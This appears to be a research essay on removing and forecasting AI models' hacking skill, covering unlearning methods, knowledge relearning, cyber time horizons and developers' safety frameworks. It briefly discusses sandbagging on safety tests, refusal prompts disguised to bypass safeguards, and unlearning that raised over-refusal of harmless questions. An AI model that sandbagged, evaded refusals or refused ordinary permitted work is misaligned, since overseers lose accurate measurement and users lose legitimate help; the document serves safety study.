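loss = average over forget tokens of ‖*h*new − *c* × *u*‖² + α × (average over retain tokens of ‖*h*new − *h*old‖²).

Here *h*new and *h*old are the activations for a token in the trained and frozen copies, ‖ ‖² is the squared distance, and α sets how much the retain set counts.

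Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10, so the target is (6, 8). A forget token with activation (1, 2) adds (1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 61 to the loss. A retain token that has drifted from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1) adds 0.01, or 1 if α is 100. Training therefore mostly moves the forget token toward (6, 8), an unusually large activation with no meaning in the rest of the model, and holds the retain token nearly still. Li and colleagues measured the loss at one layer and adjusted only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

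The RMU loss does not refer to any particular fact. It trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes text like the forget set, which may not be the same as removing the knowledge. Barez and colleagues cite a later analysis that found much of the effect comes from noise the model adds once it detects a harmful context.

The loss also does little to define which related knowledge the model should keep. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology and computing texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, so they used Wikipedia instead. As a result, RMU preserved knowledge of general biology and computer science but also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

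Collateral damage is usually measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, but the average score can easily hide large losses in a few subjects. If every subject counted equally and a model lost 30 points in each of two subjects but none elsewhere, its average would fall by only about 1 point (60/57).

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

RMU worked much better than earlier methods. In the small model Zephyr-7B, it lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%. The best of three older methods lowered it only to 43.8% and nearly destroyed the model's ability to hold a conversation. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would be worth the harm to general ability.

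Progress since then is harder to judge, because researchers have moved to different models. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It brought the model's score slightly closer to random guessing than RMU did on the same model. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without the redirection, so the method could only protect a model that stays on the developer's servers.

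LOCUS, a method from *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026), first looks for the parts of the model that matter most for the hazardous answers by swapping activations between a hazardous prompt and a similar harmless one and seeing which swaps change the result. It then finds the directions in which the two sets of activations differ and changes those while avoiding directions that general tasks use.

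The table shows scores on the computer security questions, where guessing would score 25%. The third column is the share of the model's original advantage over guessing that unlearning removed. General ability is the MMLU score, except for LOCUS, where it combines five tests.

| Method and model | Before → after | Advantage removed | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (2024), Zephyr-7B | 44.0% → 28.2% | 83% | −1.0 points |
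| RMU (2024), Yi-34B | 49.7% → 29.0% | 84% | −2.0 points |
| RMU (2024), Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% → 30.8% | 79% | −1.1 points |
| Activation redirection (2026), Zephyr-7B | 43.1% → 26.5% | 92% | −0.9 points |
| LOCUS (2026), Qwen3-8B | 61.7% → 39.9% | 59% | 4.2% lower |

LOCUS removed less of its model's advantage than RMU did in 2024, but it isn't necessarily a worse method. Its model, Qwen3-8B, started from a higher score, and a method of the same general type as RMU left it at 43.6%. Gradient ascent, the simplest approach, trains a model to predict the forget set badly. It left Qwen3-8B at an average of 39.8% over the three subjects, close to the 38.9% for LOCUS, but the model lost 12.6% of its general ability. So the recent gains are mostly in preserving general ability, and Qwen3-8B retains a good deal of the targeted knowledge after unlearning.

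The 2026 experiments covered here used models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that write exploits. They also tested the models' answers to questions, not their skill at hacking.

### Does a by-product skill have a forget set?

One general argument is that unlearning can't cleanly remove a skill that a model gained as a by-product of other training. Unlearning needs a forget set, which is a set of examples of what the model should lose. A skill that the model assembled from ordinary material may have no texts that teach it specifically, and the abilities it combines also serve tasks that the developer wants. Unlearning will therefore either miss the skill or damage those tasks, whatever the forget set contains.

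The first premise is true of all the methods described here, but a forget set doesn't have to come from the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, had another model write the harmful answers for their forget set. A developer could similarly record a model writing exploits and use the recordings. This greatly weakens the second premise, because texts that show a skill can be produced after training even if the training data contained none. The developer must first know about the skill, though, and be able to get the model to use it.

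However, recordings show only some of the ways to perform a skill. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers can delete particular documents before training but can't delete a pattern that a model has learned across many documents. Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

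Li and colleagues found plenty of passages about security on GitHub, so part of the skill of hacking is covered by texts specifically about it. Hacking also takes careful checking, which Surge AI's model learned from coding tasks and probably not from texts devoted to the subject.

Bogen and colleagues support the third premise with an example from school chemistry. A student could derive the formulas of some toxic molecules from a high school course, but a developer that removed everything in that course from a model would lose far more than it wanted to. Barez and colleagues add that removing knowledge of vulnerabilities may leave a model unable to recognize and avoid them. A coding model might then write less secure programs, which would help attackers even if they never used the model.

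Measurements by Das and Roy count against the strongest form of this premise. They compared the directions in a model's activations that matter for hazardous answers with those that matter for general tasks. They measured overlap as the average of cos² θ, where θ is the angle between matching directions in the two groups. This average is 0 if the groups have nothing in common and 1 if the hazardous directions lie entirely within the general ones. It was between 0.19 and 0.32, depending on the model and subject. A method that avoids the shared directions can therefore still change some of what matters for hazardous answers.

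But the experiments compared hazardous knowledge with general ability, not with the most closely related useful knowledge. Exploiting a software flaw probably has much more in common with repairing it than hazardous knowledge has with general ability. The argument against unlearning is strongest when the wanted and unwanted tasks share most of their steps.

### A forget set for finding flaws

Suppose a developer wants a model to keep finding flaws in order to fix them, but to stop finding them in order to exploit them. The developer records the model doing both jobs on the same program. In each recording, the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check, but one recording ends with a repair and the other with an exploit. The developer puts the exploit recording in the forget set and the repair recording in the retain set.

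Up to the point where they part, the two recordings could be identical. A language model of the usual kind computes a token's activation only from the text so far, so each shared token has the same activation *h* in both. RMU then pulls *h* in two directions. If a token counts equally in both sets, its part of the loss is

‖*h* − *c* × *u*‖² + α × ‖*h* − *h*old‖²,

which is smallest when

*h* = (*c* × *u* + α × *h*old) / (1 + α).

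With α = 1, the activation ends up halfway between its original value and the meaningless target. With α = 9, it moves a tenth of the way there. α controls how much worse the model gets at finding flaws, but the loss is the same for attack and defense.

The developer could avoid the conflict by stating the purpose at the start of each recording. The texts would then differ from the first line, so the model could learn to treat them differently. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) takes roughly this approach, using pairs of hazardous and harmless requests on the same subject. The method finds the directions the model's activations take on the harmless requests, then allows unlearning to change the model only in other directions. In theory, the model's responses to the harmless requests should be almost unaffected.

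In Ronchetti's experiments, Qwen3.5-4B went from complying with 22.5% of the hazardous requests to 3.9%, and it still complied with all 519 harmless ones. But its score on the WMDP computer security questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model toward refusing and does not erase the facts. Another model, SmolLM3-3B, almost never refused hazardous requests before or after unlearning.

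The evidence that the model keeps its knowledge of neighboring science is also limited, because "accuracy" on the harmless requests measures only whether the model answered rather than refused. It could have given worse answers than before and still scored 100%. In a third model, Granite-4.2-3B, the WMDP score did fall substantially, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but MMLU fell from 52.4% to 32.3%. Ronchetti reports that whenever the WMDP score fell by much, the MMLU score fell too.

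A model that separates the two jobs by their stated purpose is also vulnerable to attackers who claim to be fixing the program.

The developer could instead put only the exploit writing, the final part of the recordings, in the forget set. This seems more promising because a model can be good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them, as Opus 4.7 was after Anthropic tried to reduce its cyber skill. But this approach removes a different skill from the one the developer started with. The model would still find flaws for an attacker, who could write the exploit some other way, and defenders would lose a tool for testing how serious a flaw is.

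### When unlearning spreads

The argument about forget sets depends on the assumption that unlearning removes roughly what the developer includes in the set. If unlearning also weakened related abilities, a few recordings of exploits might be enough to weaken the whole skill.

Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning can greatly reduce unsafe answers even to harmful requests that weren't used in training. They applied unlearning to two models, using 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless conversations, then tested them on 100 other harmful requests, disguised with prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. The share of unsafe answers fell from 67.8% to 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.2% to 1.7% for Mistral-7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same training requests only lowered the rates to 54.3% and 27.3%.

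The models also kept closely related harmless knowledge. One training request was about stealing card details at cash machines, but Llama could still explain how cash machines work and what protects them from fraud. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions of this kind, and the models gave detailed, useful answers to 97% and 99% of them. This is good evidence that unlearning doesn't always ruin neighboring knowledge.

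This result is less encouraging about by-product skills because of how the effect seems to spread. Harmful answers on different subjects often begin by promising a plan and include some of the same steps, and the models represent them in similar ways internally. Unlearning made those shared openings extremely unlikely after a harmful request, but a similar opening stayed almost as likely as before after a question about business etiquette in Japan. The models seem to have learned, at least in part, not to produce a certain kind of answer, which is closer to a change in tendency than a loss of ability.

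Unlearning also made Llama more likely to refuse harmless questions that sound harmful. It refused 29.6% of a set of such questions, up from 4.0%. Including questions like these in the training can reduce these refusals.

Unlearning spread least where harm depends on context or comes from knowledge scattered over many subjects. Looking for a flaw in someone's program is harmful or helpful depending on who is asking, and the result may not look harmful. Exploit code is easier to recognize, so unlearning some exploits might well reduce others, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

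More recent results suggest that hazardous knowledge itself spreads less. Das and Roy unlearned one of WMDP's three subjects and found little effect on the other two. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues is loose, because Das and Roy counted right answers while Zhang and colleagues counted unsafe ones, but the contrast fits the difference between stereotypes and facts that Farashah and colleagues found across languages.

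### Knowledge that comes back

In 2024, knowledge removed by unlearning seemed hard to recover. Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of models treated with RMU, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also searched automatically for prompts that would get Yi-34B to answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the model treated with an early version of RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

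Later work showed that further training can restore the knowledge, even when the new training data doesn't contain it. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning when the forget and retain sets overlap, reports that models that had unlearned biology papers regained some of that knowledge after training on harmless general-purpose text. If the text didn't contain the knowledge, the models must still have had it in some form. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that unlearning methods based on fine-tuning typically hide an ability but leave most of what produces it in place.

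Researchers disagree about why harmless text has this effect. *BLUR* attributes it mainly to how close the new text's topic is to what the model unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. The effect would be harder to prevent if sentence structure is the cause, because a developer can keep related subjects out of later training but can hardly avoid every text with a similar structure.

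Several methods from 2026 aim to make unlearning last longer. Das and Roy compared methods from about the same starting score and found that models treated with LOCUS generally recovered the skill more slowly, though their scores still rose substantially with more training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that models treated with a common unlearning method easily recover the skill, and that adding two terms to the method's loss prevents this. The experiment covered one subject and one small, older model, so it is too early to say that the problem is solved.

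Ronchetti also reports that Qwen3.5-4B showed no recovery over 100 steps of training on hazardous text. But unlearning had lowered its WMDP score by only about 1 percentage point, or roughly 24 questions out of 1,987, so there was very little to recover. A better test would use a model that had lost a lot of knowledge.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data did not improve after further training on unrelated text. This makes sense if unlearning hides knowledge, because the filtered models never had that knowledge to recover.

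Recovery is an obvious problem for models whose weights are public, but a developer that keeps its model private may also undo the unlearning by accident when it updates the model for some other reason. If a skill was a by-product of training on code, more training on code could produce it again, even if unlearning had removed it completely. A developer that keeps improving its model's programming would have to repeat its exploit tests after each round of training, and perhaps the unlearning too.

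## Forecasting cyber skill from general progress

Testing a model's exploit skill after every round of training takes time and money, so it would help developers to know in advance when the skill is about to grow. If hacking skill is a by-product of general progress, rising scores on ordinary programming tests should give some warning. Cyber skill rose sharply during 2026, which provides a test of how well such forecasts have worked so far.

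### GPT-5.5 and a conditional prediction

In April 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%. Mythos Preview scored 73% in AISI's first report on it, so differences of a few points mean little.

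GPT-5.5 also became the second model to finish the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. In May, the institute reported GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview was part of a wider trend in which hacking skill comes as a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and programming. It predicted that, if this explanation is right, further increases in hacking skill should follow soon. All the leading developers are working on those general skills, so none would need to work on hacking specifically to produce the next increase.

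Anthropic had expected competitors to need at least six months, and perhaps as many as 18, to catch up, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI caught up in less than a month on the institute's tests.

More increases followed. By July, four publicly released models had finished the company network, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. These results come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the institute wrote with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes the hardest, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's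 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

The prediction came true, but this only weakly supports the explanation behind it. Hacking skill would also have kept rising if every company had been training its models on attacks, as Beren suspects Anthropic did. Suppose further increases were 95% likely if the skill was a by-product and 85% likely if companies were training for it. Seeing those increases should multiply the odds that the skill was a by-product by only 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.1. Claude Opus 5 is better evidence, because Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of that model's training and the skill still rose.

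### Cyber time horizons

A time horizon measures a model's skill by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks the model can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the institute applies this measure to hacking. The institute assigns a human completion time to each task in a set of self-contained exercises. It timed real experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

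To measure progress, the institute fits an exponential curve to the best models available at each date. If *H*₀ is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time, the horizon after *t* months is

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

In November 2025 the institute estimated that *d* was 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes under the older estimate and about 94 minutes under the newer one.

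Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster curve. Someone who had extrapolated that curve in February would have greatly underestimated the improvement. The institute doesn't know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

It is also hard to tell how far above the curve they were, because the institute had few tasks difficult enough to test them. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. The results give a rough lower limit on each model's horizon but very little information about the upper limit.

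Other groups' estimates are similar. Data from METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling time for hacking of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. Programming and hacking have therefore improved at about the same pace, as one would expect if general progress drives both, or if developers were putting more and more effort into each.

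The jump in April does not distinguish between these explanations either. Mythos Preview's hacking skill rose faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic also reports above-trend gains in its assessment of automated research and development, so the model's general improvement may have been unusually large too.

All these doubling times depend on how much computing power the testers allow. The institute stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old models with new ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* repeated the estimates with a limit of 50 million tokens. The best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. If the 4.7-month doubling time shortened by the same ratio, it would be about 2.9 months, though the institute fitted the two trends to different sets of models.

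Newer models make better use of a large token budget, and long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit reduces the newest models' performance most on the hardest tasks. No model finished the 32-step network with fewer than 30 million tokens. A forecast based on tests with small token budgets can therefore be too low even if the curve fits every data point.

Newer models also did worse than the ones before them on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so a trend in overall hacking skill is a poor predictor of skill at any single technique.

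### Predicting one subject from another

The time-horizon method forecasts hacking skill from past hacking scores. If hacking skill is a by-product of training on other things, scores in other subjects should also predict it.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed a way to predict a model's performance on harder tasks from its scores on standard tests in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Researchers normally study how skill grows with scale by training a series of models, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used the published scores of about 100 existing models. A few underlying numbers accounted for most of the differences between models on standard tests, and performance on a harder task followed a smooth S-shaped curve as those numbers rose. By fitting the curve to weaker models, they predicted fairly accurately how well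 GPT-4 would do as an agent, even though the standard tests included no agent tasks.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tries to measure differences in skill between models using tests that have become too easy. When two models both solve a task, one may solve it more skillfully, and the transcript (the full record of the attempt) can show the difference. The researchers took tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved. They showed pairs of correct transcripts to another language model, the judge, and asked which came from the more capable model. They used comparisons between earlier models, whose skill was already known, to convert the judge's choices into a predicted skill for each new model. They then checked the prediction against the new model's results on harder tasks.

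They expressed skill as a single number per subject. On science questions, for example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b was at 0.01 and the much stronger GLM-5.2 at 1.71. The error of a prediction is

(predicted skill − measured skill)²,

averaged over 16 new models. The baseline predicts that every new model will be exactly as good as the average earlier one.

| Transcripts used | Error in predicting coding skill | Error in predicting cyber skill |
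|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Cyber | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 2.52 | 1.16 |
| Science | 1.59 | 0.94 |

Coding transcripts predicted cyber skill nearly as well as cyber transcripts did. Their error was 0.33, which means the predictions were typically off by about 0.57 on the skill scale, compared with 1.18 for the baseline. Mathematics and science transcripts did not predict cyber or coding skill significantly better than the baseline, and mathematics transcripts predicted coding skill worse than the baseline did. Coding and cyber transcripts predicted mathematics and science skill about as well as those subjects' own transcripts did.

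A developer watching for hacking skill should therefore learn much more from its model's programming than from its mathematics. The reason may be the format of the tests rather than their subject matter. In the coding and cyber tests, models used tools over many turns, while in the mathematics and science tests they answered questions. A general ability to work through long tasks may carry over from coding to hacking, like the work habits that Surge AI's researchers described. Testing this would require agent tasks in mathematics or science, or simple question-and-answer tests in security.

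The cyber results also come from only two public benchmarks and mostly from models with public weights. The failure of mathematics transcripts to predict cyber skill seems to conflict with Ruan and colleagues' success in predicting agent performance from ordinary tests. But Ruan and colleagues used scores from tests that still separate models, while the transcript method uses only correct answers to easy questions. Agents were also much weaker in 2024 and may have been limited by different things than they are now.

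### Ten steps in a row

Even an accurate forecast of the underlying skill can miss the point at which it becomes dangerous, because many attacks fail unless every step works. The earlier arithmetic for a 30-step exploit applies to shorter attacks too. With ten steps and a chance *p* of success at each, the chance of completing the attack is *p*¹⁰:

- at 70% per step, the model completes 0.70¹⁰, or about 3% of attacks;
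- at 80%, about 11%;
- at 90%, about 35%;
- at 95%, about 60%.

The chance of success at each step rises by 25 percentage points over this range, while the chance of completing the attack rises by 57 points, mostly near the top of the range. A tester who ran the weakest model ten times would have about a 75% chance of seeing no successes, and might well record that the model lacked the skill.

Researchers had been arguing about sudden jumps in ability for years before Mythos Preview went from 2 working Firefox exploits to 181. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) listed dozens of abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, for which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. The paper argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from small models.

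Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from how the tests were scored. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under one of two measures that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right with probability of roughly *p*⁵, which rises much more sharply than *p* as the model improves. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how much of each answer was wrong, the sudden jump became a steady improvement.

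Later work partly supports each side. Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities thought to appear suddenly improve smoothly, in a way that can be predicted from weaker models. But in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. This happened even with measures that give partial credit, so the choice of scoring method can't explain every jump.

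The jump matters for safety whichever side is right about its cause. An attacker gets little from an exploit that almost works, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that measures the danger. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument gives testers a reason to record partial progress as well, because signs of partial progress may give warning before the first complete success. More warning would have been useful in a case UK AISI mentions, where success rates on the hardest tasks set by the security company Irregular rose from near zero to about 60%.

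The institute's company network offers a test of the simple arithmetic, because the institute records both the average number of steps completed and the number of completed attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance on its ranges improved steadily each time the computing budget was multiplied. But no model completed the network until Mythos Preview.

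Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. Then the average number of steps completed is

*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³²,

and the chance of finishing is *p*³². For each model, we can find the *p* that gives its actual average and work out how often it should have finished.

| Model | Average steps | Finished | Expected if steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
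| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

All the models finished less often than expected. Any one shortfall could be bad luck, since a model with a 22% chance would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. Together, the shortfalls suggest that some steps are much harder than others and that models get stuck there. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute could not tell from this whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going.

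If a few hard steps decide whether an attack succeeds, average performance across all steps only loosely predicts when a model will first complete one. Models could improve on the easy steps for several generations without completing an attack, then start completing them often once they can get past the main obstacle. A forecaster would need to know which steps stop current models and how quickly models are improving at those steps.

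### Forecasts when training changes

Coding and hacking skill have risen together across many models, but released models differ in too many ways for this to show that training on code caused the hacking skill.

Whether hacking scores rise because of general skill or attack practice may not matter for forecasting while developers keep training models in the same way, but it matters a great deal once a developer changes its training. Suppose each point of general skill adds 1 point to a hacking score, and each unit of attack practice also adds 1. If every developer adds a unit of practice for each point of general skill, the hacking score will rise by 2 for each point of general skill, and a forecaster who looks only at the scores will predict that this continues. The forecast will be twice the true increase for a developer that stops the attack practice, and too low for one that doubles it,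 since that developer's score will rise by 3.

The usual link between general progress and cyber skill may have been weaker for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading American models. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while those models averaged 20. It did better on the company network, which it finished once in ten attempts.

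The Decoder suggests that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, as a US government adviser has alleged. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about attacks, so those answers would include a lot of programming but very little exploit writing. That would fit the distillation experiments of Li, Kong and colleagues, in which student models with an unrelated teacher model improved mainly on the kind of question they practiced. But the allegation is unproven, and the institutes that tested Kimi K3 did not offer this explanation. Kimi K3 may instead have reached the same stage as Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, when Opus could already program well but could hardly write exploits.

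The same uncertainty affects forecasts for open models in general. In July AISI estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that this gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If those jumps came from general progress, open models should make them too as they continue to improve. If they came from training on attack exercises, the timing depends on when the developers of open models decide to build similar exercises.

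One set of forecasts became much less accurate after a change in training. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* applied its method to early 2025, using a judge that had seen only models from before reasoning models became common. The judge's average error in mathematics was 0.24 for new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for reasoning models, whose skill it underestimated by 2 to 3 points on the study's scale. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge removed only about half of the error.

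The change in training that produced reasoning models was public, but a developer may not disclose that it has added attack exercises to reinforcement learning or removed them. Its model's programming scores might hardly change. Outside forecasters would then have no reason to doubt a prediction of its cyber skill based on those scores until somebody tested the model on exploits directly.

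## Deciding which dangerous skills to test for

Forecasts of a model's hacking skill can fail when its developer changes how it is trained, so developers also need to test for the skill directly. Such tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Good evaluations take a lot of expert time, and no developer can run one for every conceivable skill, so the large developers publish frameworks that list the harms they test for. A developer may not think to list a harm that depends on a by-product skill, because nobody was trying to build that skill.

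### Four lists compared

Three of the four main frameworks are company policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The fourth is the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Framework | Risks listed | What prompts an assessment | Unlisted risks |
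|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | A much more capable model, plus a report every 3 to 6 months | Must explain how it chooses risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Any release or change that might cross a danger threshold | Reviews its list periodically |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI | A new frontier model, or a clear improvement in an old one | Adds risks when it revises the framework |
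| EU code, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Release in the EU, plus lighter tests during development | Must consider them for each model |

All four lists include biological weapons. Only Anthropic's list omits hacking, which is surprising because the company withheld a model over its hacking skill.

OpenAI gives the most explicit criteria for adding a risk to its list. The skill must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be impossible to cause with older tools, such as those available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the skill. This last condition is hard to meet for skills that emerge as by-products of training, since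 people rarely build tests for skills they don't expect.

OpenAI can put risks that don't meet these conditions on a second list for further research. The list currently has five entries, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging (doing worse on a safety test than in real use). OpenAI studies them and periodically reviews the findings, but it doesn't commit to measuring these risks before every release.

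OpenAI's testing rules cover every frontier model that the company plans to release, and also minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The rule for minor updates depends on somebody noticing the increase. If a model is below the danger threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for versions fine-tuned from it, unless there is reason to believe that they are significantly more capable. When Surge AI trained a model on office work, its programming also improved. A developer following OpenAI's rule might have had no reason to suspect that improvement.

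From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment whenever effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method) grew fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements in post-training. The current policy instead requires a new analysis when a public model is "significantly more capable" than those already analyzed. This standard can account for progress that a compute figure would miss, but it leaves the company to decide what counts as significant.

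The EU code places the strongest duty on developers to look beyond its list. For each model, they must consider other large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. They must also do open-ended testing, which is meant to reveal unexpected behavior and abilities. But the code presents this testing as a way to understand a risk the developer is already assessing, so in practice the search may stay close to known dangers.

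Some companies also have two lists of risks because of legal requirements. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. A year later, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation along with hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says this second framework shows how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the EU code, while the older one remains the foundation.

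### The status of the Mythos Preview decision

The system card for Mythos Preview has one section for tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy and another for cyber tests. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misalignment, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

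A footnote states that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The skill that mattered most to the decision was not on the policy's list, and Anthropic could have released the model without breaking the policy.

Anthropic's written commitment to assess hacking is not in its Responsible Scaling Policy but in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet California's law. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offense, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework also sets a lower threshold for harm. The Responsible Scaling Policy is about extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, while the framework includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people and financial damage of $1 billion. An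 attack on a hospital network or a payment system could plausibly meet the lower threshold while falling far short of the higher one, which may be why only the framework lists hacking.

The footnote rules out only the Responsible Scaling Policy as the source of the decision. But the card describes the restriction as a choice Anthropic made after seeing what the model could do, and cites no rule that required it.

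There is a good case for leaving room for such choices, because no policy can anticipate every danger and a company that did only what its policy required would be less safe. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) lists a clarification made on April 2, five days before the company announced the model, that it remains free to take measures such as pausing development even when the policy does not require them.

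The disadvantage is that a voluntary choice doesn't bind the company next time. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but reviewers would have little to check in a decision the policy didn't govern. Competitors and the public also have no stated threshold for judging the next model.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed legislation that would require all frontier developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company cited Mythos Preview as evidence that these risks are real. But when Anthropic revised its own policy in July, it still did not add a threshold for hacking.

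OpenAI's model Astra gives some idea of what a listed threshold adds. OpenAI's framework has two levels for each risk. Models at the "High" level need safeguards before release, and those at "Critical" also need them during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical for hacking. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many of the model's training and testing jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model.

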